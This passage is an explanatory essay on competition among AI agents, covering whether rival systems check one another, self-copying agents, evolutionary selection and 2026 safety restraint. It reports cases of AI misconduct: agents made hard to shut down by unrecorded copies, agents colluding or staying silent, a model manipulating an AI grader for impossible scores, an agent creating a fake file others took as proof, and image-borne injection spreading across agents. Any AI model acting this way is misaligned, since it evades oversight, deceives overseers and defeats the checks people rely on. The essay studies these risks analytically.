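Agents that are hard to stop can become more common because the others get switched off. Suppose companies run 1,000 agents, including 100 that are hard to stop because they have started copies that nobody recorded. Each year the companies try to retire 30% of each kind. They always succeed with the ordinary agents, but only half the time with the others. After five years, about 151 ordinary agents and 44 hard-to-stop ones remain, raising the hard-to-stop share from 10% to 23%. As with the corner-cutters that happened to pass tests, this can happen without the agents wanting to survive. Adding new agents that are easy to stop would lower the share, but the 44 would still be running.

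In a simple version of this problem, an agent assigns work to sub-agents, which keep running after someone shuts the first agent down. Feral AI would be harder to deal with because, as Reid and colleagues point out, nobody has the authority to shut it down everywhere on the open internet. More speculatively, Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents that rely on one another might act together to keep the group running, even if none would do so alone.

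People may also deliberately build systems that are hard to stop. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", an automated system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. It was useful as a deterrent because killing the leaders wouldn't prevent retaliation. Hammond and colleagues note that some threats and promises are believable only if no person can intervene, which gives rivals a reason to entrust them to AI agents. Such binding promises could keep AI systems from fighting, but they may also make it impossible for people to stop those systems.

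### The case that rivals keep one another in check

Some researchers think people would be safer with many competing AI systems than with one. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler described advanced AI as a collection of specialised services, not a single agent with its own plans. One system could propose a design while others looked for flaws and tested it. A harmful design would succeed only if the systems checking it missed the problem or helped hide it. Developers could make collusion difficult by giving the systems different knowledge and goals and by limiting communication between them.

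Several imperfect checkers can be much better than one. If each of five rivals has an independent 30% chance of noticing an agent's hidden misconduct, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. Large conspiracies are also hard to keep secret. If 20 systems take part and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing the conspiracy, the chance of exposure is 64%. AI checkers can keep up with 600 actions an hour, and their owners may win customers by exposing a competitor.

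Rivals might also notice problems that tests miss. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so developers could overlook dangerous capabilities before release. A rival's agent would encounter the system in real use, when nothing would indicate a test.

If an AI system misbehaved, others could help stop it. LeCun told *Time* in 2024 that smarter, well-behaved AI systems would take down bad ones, much as police and armies protect people from other people. Gruetzemacher also lists "countermeasure AI" among the early responses to a system that is deliberately undermining human control.

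In his 2009 essay *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should care less about whether machines share their values than about whether machines obey the same laws as people. He reasoned that machines would need laws to trade and keep the peace among themselves. Taking people's property could weaken the laws that protected the machines' own, so even machines far more capable than people might leave them and their property alone without caring about them.

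### When the checks fail

The 83% chance of detection depends on the five rivals missing different things. If they all miss the same things, the chance falls to 30%, the same as with one rival. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Using models from different companies doesn't always solve this problem. In 2025, four agents in AI Village, a public experiment with models from several companies, spent four days searching for a list of 93 contacts that OpenAI's o3 had made up. A Claude agent looking for the list created an empty file with a fitting name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. They kept searching even though people repeatedly told them there was no list.

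Rivals may also notice misconduct and keep quiet about it. Suppose agents at two companies each have evidence of the other company's misconduct. Exposing it would win a company $5 million of business, but retaliation would cost it $8 million, so both agents stay silent. A third company with nothing to hide would have no such reason to stay silent. But agents have already kept prices high together without being told to, and no agent in the Hugging Face incident tried to alert a person. Drexler argued in 2022 that developers could readily prevent collusion by controlling how systems communicate and what they learn from. Hammond and colleagues reply that very few researchers have tested how well AI oversight withstands collusion.

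An agent might also manipulate the system that checks it. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on 120 invented documents that described how certain instructions can manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When told that another language model would do the scoring, it attempted such manipulation in 4% of cases, without being instructed to, and obtained scores of 1,000 on a scale of 0 to 10. It never tried this when told that a person would score the reviews. The model is now very old.

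Even when the checks work, they may protect only the AI systems. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the balance of power among themselves by each taking part of Poland. Hanson's argument has a similar weakness, because colonial powers often respected one another's property while seizing land from the people who lived there. AI systems could enforce laws among themselves and still agree to exclude humans.

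People take part in oversight if the AI checkers report to them and they have the power to act. But a checker that watches 600 actions an hour might raise more alarms than a person can investigate. Someone would then have to choose which alarms people see. If another AI system made that choice, people would still depend on a judgement they couldn't fully check.

A balance of power also requires defenders to stop attacks before they do irreparable damage. More systems can help attackers as well as defenders. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which individual models produced deliberately vulnerable code less than 3% of the time. Combining a capable but cautious model with a weaker, less restricted one raised the success rate to 43%. An attacker can therefore get around one developer's precautions by using another developer's model for the part the first model would refuse.

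Attacks can also spread quickly between agents. In another experiment, a single image carrying malicious instructions could compromise a network of up to a million agents. If the number of compromised agents doubled at each step, it would pass a million after 20 steps.

Defenders have advantages too. They can repair a flaw in every copy of a system at once, and banks can often reverse fraudulent payments. But nobody can recall an engineered virus after its release. Rival AI systems therefore offer better protection against fraud than against weapons that need to work only once.

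### Many rivals or one dominant system

If one system dominated the others, its owner would have little competitive reason to skip safety reviews. But no rival could expose the system's misconduct or help people stop it, and customers couldn't switch to another supplier. If the system obeyed its owner, it could also give that owner enormous power over everyone else.

Whether rivalry among AI systems makes the world safer depends partly on how well the systems can stop one another. Suppose each system has a 1% chance each year of attempting something catastrophic.

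| Number of systems | Attempts that others stop | Chance of catastrophe each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 95% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 50% | 39% |

Ten rival systems are safer than one dominant system only if they stop more than about nine in ten attacks, and a hundred are safer only if they stop more than about 99 in 100. Adding systems therefore makes people safer only if defence improves enough to offset the additional potential attackers.

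The chance that an AI system attempts a takeover would probably differ between a world with competing systems and a world with one dominant system. Competition could raise it by encouraging developers to cut back on safety, as in the race model. But people would have a better chance of recovering from an attack by one of several rivals than from a takeover by a dominant system, because other powerful systems might still help them.

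Rivalry is most likely to protect oversight where people can undo mistakes, independent companies profit from exposing them, and a court or regulator acts on the evidence. Payment fraud comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Rivalry is most likely to weaken oversight where customers reward speed and most of the harm falls on people who aren't customers. In the same market, rivals could quickly expose agents that cheat customers but ignore agents that harm anyone else.

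Having many AI agents doesn't guarantee that power is widely shared, because agents controlled by the same person aren't independent checks. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them.

A balance of power among AI systems might not last. More capable agents tend to get better deals from weaker ones, and their owners can spend the profits on computing power that makes them more capable still. Rivals could weaken human oversight for years to keep up with one another, and one of them could still win. People would then have to control a dominant system with whatever oversight remained.

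## Whether competition can be restrained

If AI systems compete by default but are not inherently competitive, their competition is inevitable only if no one can prevent it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks more broadly when competition, rather than choice, determines what the world becomes.

Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The main historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers had poorer diets and more disease, but no group could have preserved the old way of life for everyone, because its neighbours would still have farmed. Competition that people set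 up for a purpose, such as an election, doesn't count as evolutionary in this sense.

Competition can also change what the competitors want. Assadi imagines digital minds that copy themselves and gradually become more devoted to work, because the more devoted ones do better. If someone later gained the power to stop the competition, it might already have changed the values they would use to decide. Stopping it then may not restore what earlier restraint would have preserved.

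### Three ways to avoid an evolutionary future

Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. The first is a world government, one form of Bostrom's singleton, which could ban advantageous but unwanted practices.

The second is strong coordination among many parties. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited licences, divided the water into numbered spots and assigned the spots by lot. Each fisher moved to the next spot every day, and the fishers enforced the system themselves. Countries also limited CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, without a world government. AI developers would find the Alanya system harder to copy, because they can't see a rival's secret training run the way a fisher can see a boat in the wrong spot.

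The third condition is a strong advantage for defence, which would let a community ignore its competitors without being vulnerable to them. Before long-distance navigation, the Andaman Islanders may have kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them, but distance doesn't protect a community from software.

Assadi combines the conditions into a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ A × B × C

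- A is the chance that there will be no world government.
- B is the chance that there will be no strong coordination, given that there is no world government.
- C is the chance that defence will have no strong advantage, given that the other two conditions have failed.

Someone who puts these chances at 80%, 50% and 70% has to accept at least a 28% chance of an evolutionary future, leaving aside the possibility that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. An optimist who puts all three at 20% gets a minimum of 0.8%. But if countries failed to form a world government because they couldn't trust one another, they would probably struggle to keep treaties too. Raising B and C to 60% for this reason increases the minimum to 7.2%.

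The formula assumes that competition will decide the future if all three conditions fail. Boudry and Friederich could dispute this by pointing to airline safety. If selection favours what people want, people may get a future they would have chosen anyway. The conditions also don't guarantee a good future, because they only make choice possible. A world government might collapse, or it might become a lasting tyranny, since a state without rivals can stagnate without falling behind.

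People keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. Assadi suggests that people may be able to do this only temporarily, because it depends on their wealth and on technology changing too fast for selection to settle on what works best. Rapid technological change would give AI systems less protection from selection, because agents that copied themselves daily would go through hundreds of generations in a year.

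### Controlling copying and inheritance

Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and unequal copying, so people could interrupt it at any of these points. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose controlling replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. If every new copy needed a person's approval, an agent that was good at spreading would gain nothing from that ability. The researchers want this control to be centralised and "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

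Such strict control is hard to achieve for models whose parameters are already public. A gate also wouldn't stop people from choosing badly, since a company could approve a thousand copies of its most ruthless sales agent without breaking the rules.

Regulators would also have to decide which systems need a gate. Rana and Singh propose assessing five properties:

- whether the system can replicate or create new instances by itself
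- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting itself or merging with another model
- whether rewards, sales, benchmarks or the ability to evade control determine which versions survive
- whether it has access to an environment such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

A rule based on this list still needs to specify how many of the five properties a system must have. Requiring all five would have excluded the agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market, even though selection changed them within 25 rounds. Those agents couldn't copy themselves or use the internet, but they had three of the properties: inherited prompts, a model that varied those prompts, and a risk of bankruptcy. Requiring only one property would cover a huge number of ordinary products.

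Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, much as dog breeders keep pedigrees, covering prompts, memories, tools, merged models and the reward models used in training. Agents could not acquire cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision, and each variant would carry a revocable signature. If investigators traced a harmful trait to a component, they could withdraw every registered variant that contained it.

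This would interrupt inheritance, but only where the records were complete. Models can also pick up unwanted traits from teacher models, so the records would have to include teachers as well as direct ancestors. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends that an independent party verify and authorise each update. It also identifies two unsolved problems. Updates may not preserve safety when developers combine them, and the AI systems that judge the updates may themselves change.

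### An AI Leviathan

Hendrycks suggests that cooperating AI systems could band together, with help from people, against any system that tried to dominate the rest. He calls this coalition an "AI Leviathan", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's term for a collective with a monopoly on legitimate violence. Human groups have often restrained would-be tyrants in a similar way, partly because weapons let a weak person defeat a strong one.

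A Leviathan, a coalition whose members defend one another, would remove the reward for aggression because an attacker would have to fight them all. But the coalition would be useless against an agent stronger than all the others combined, and Hendrycks notes that power and wealth often become highly concentrated. AI systems may also prove hard to destroy, in which case the weak would have nothing like the weapons that make people roughly equal in their ability to kill each other.

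The coalition might also become the ruler. If it could defeat any AI system, it could probably defeat people too, unless it depended on them. Hendrycks therefore wants to make AI systems depend on people, for example by designing them so that they can't function properly without human wellbeing. He compares this to corals, which shelter algae and receive as much as 90% of the organic material the algae produce by photosynthesis.

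But the coral naturally needs its algae, while people would have to make AI systems depend on them. Hendrycks concedes that AI systems might eventually evolve to lose this dependence, because systems that didn't need people would be more efficient. He still thinks a group of AI systems with different goals would plausibly be less risky than a single powerful one. That advantage would largely disappear if most of the group were copies of the same model, as most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were.

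### Cooperative training and legal liability

Developers could also try to remove selfish behaviour before selection can favour it. Hendrycks describes, for example, an "artificial conscience", a separate module that checks the actions an agent is considering and blocks the immoral ones. It would work even when no inspector was watching. But it would also limit what the agent could do, so some customers may prefer an agent without one.

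Even if every agent had good intentions, the results could be bad. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that neighbourhoods can become highly segregated even if all the residents want some diversity. Developers who train agents to cooperate also have to specify with whom, because agents can cooperate very well with one another in doing harm, as those that attacked Hugging Face did.

Legal liability changes the incentive instead. Hendrycks imagines companies telling their agents to obey the law only when the fines would exceed the profits. Suppose an agent can make $1 million by breaking a rule, and regulators catch one violation in ten. The fine has to be more than $10 million for breaking the rule to lose money on average. Garra's pricing agents responded to expected damages of this kind. But fines, like accident damages, lose their deterrent effect when a company can't afford to pay them.

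Liability also requires a defendant. A feral AI system has no owner who profits from its behaviour, so a fine would give nobody a reason to correct it. If investigators could identify whoever released it, a court could punish that person, but the system would keep running.

Hendrycks favours regulation like that of aviation, and reports that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years. He adds that aviation rules "are written in blood", meaning that they followed accidents, and wants AI rules to be in place before accidents happen. Waiting to learn from an accident would fail if the accident left people unable to change the rules.

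### Whether rivals held back in 2026

A developer can hold back alone, under an agreement with its rivals, or because a government forces them all to. A developer that holds back alone falls behind if its rivals continue, as in the race model. An agreement prevents this only if the rivals keep it, and enforcement works only on developers the government can reach.

One example of unilateral restraint is a training delay at Anthropic, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed in an essay published on November 30. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay the same day.

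Anthropic delayed pretraining, the longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that Anthropic wanted better alignment and security for the model, and was not reacting to an incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

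The delay probably did much less to slow AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is still small because Anthropic's other research continued during the delay.

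Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. This could matter more, because the wait recurs with each model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and that a 60-day wait, the low end of the range Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by 126. The delays are this short because researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

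Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the promised 14-day delay to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. The delay does show that a leading developer will give up some time without a binding promise from its rivals, but not that it would give up its competitive position.

The White House accord of September 29 is an example of agreed restraint. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised stronger internal controls and independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the arrangement as self-regulatory. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have until December 31 to hire outside auditors, and that control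 standards and board reviews are scheduled for January.

These promises cover how companies check their work but don't limit how fast they do it, so a company can keep them and compete as hard as before. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump also supported building data centers rapidly. Competitors did agree to a common set of checks. That is easier than agreeing to slow down, but auditors could later help verify a more demanding deal.

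Talks between the United States and China have produced fewer verifiable results. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the two countries would hold regular talks and set up a channel for AI incidents. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. The incident channel could stop an accident from becoming a war, but neither country has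 publicly accepted a limit on developing AI.

Enforced restraint is still mostly a proposal. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Amodei wants laws that require testing, place independent evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block dangerous training or releases. Such laws could relieve US companies of the fear that being careful would make them lose to a careless domestic competitor.

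Restraints on US developers wouldn't bind Chinese developers, which Amodei says are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. Amodei opposes a pause because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. They disagree partly about how much time safety research needs. If a few extra months were enough, the United States might be able to slow down for that long without losing its lead, but it couldn't do so for several years.

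A panel of forecasters from the Swift Centre estimated a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, voluntary or compulsory, would delay by a year or more the arrival of AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work (Oscar, *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*).

### Why one defector may matter more

Suppose 20 developers agree to a safety rule, and each has a 95% chance of keeping it in a given year. On average, 19 of them comply. If the rule requires better brakes on cars, people get about 95% of the benefit. But if it forbids releasing agents that copy themselves, one violation might be enough to start a population that nobody controls, and the chance that all 20 developers comply is only 36%.

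A government can stop an unsafe car from spreading by closing the factory, because every unit has to be built there and sold to a buyer. A self-copying agent doesn't need its maker after release, so it can keep spreading just as fast even if the maker regrets releasing it, goes bankrupt or goes to prison.

A single release wouldn't always succeed. Suppose each copy makes ten more in a day and then stops running. If defenders catch 92% of the new copies, each one leaves an average of 0.8 successors, and the lineage dies out after about five copies in all. If they catch 88%, each leaves 1.2, and after 20 days an average of about 38 copies are running and the number is still growing. Defenders therefore don't need the complete control that Müller and colleagues demand, but the faster agents copy themselves, the larger the share of new copies defenders must catch.

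Agents that can improve themselves would leave people even less time to notice a lone defector. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares different kinds of evolution in a mathematical model. Natural selection alone can be extremely slow when the best-adapted lineage starts out rare, so people would have time to notice. Passing on learned improvements shortens that time, and agents that design and select their own variants shorten it further, provided they learn well enough.

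### What verification would need

Each party to an agreement would have to know how much computing power the others had and what they were using it for. Lifland is more hopeful than Amodei about limiting the computing power companies devote to AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe, but counting the chips in large data centers wouldn't reveal a small agent spreading through hacked computers.

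Inspectors would also need to confirm that a company was running the model it had registered, without learning enough to copy it. Assadi describes a similar problem with nuclear weapons, since a country may be unable to prove that it could retaliate after an attack without making that ability easier to destroy. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a claim without revealing the information behind it, might eventually help.

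Both sides would have to trust the inspection software too. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write a program for checking nuclear warheads that looked legitimate but contained a hidden flaw. The winning program could mistake an object with very little nuclear material for a warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Assadi uses the contest as a warning about "treaty bots", machines that rivals might build together to get around commitment problems by enforcing their agreements.

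Countries caught cheating would also need to face a penalty. Assadi cites a proposal for countries to deposit large sums when they sign an environmental treaty and lose the money if they break it. A deposit might deter a country from exceeding a limit on chips, but probably not if it believed cheating would let it dominate the world.

Inspectors would also have to work quickly. If they took a year to discover a secret training run, it could already have erased a lead of 6 to 12 months. Even monthly inspections could be far too slow for self-copying agents. An agent that doubled its numbers every day would have about a thousand copies after 10 days and, if it could find enough computers, about a billion after 30.
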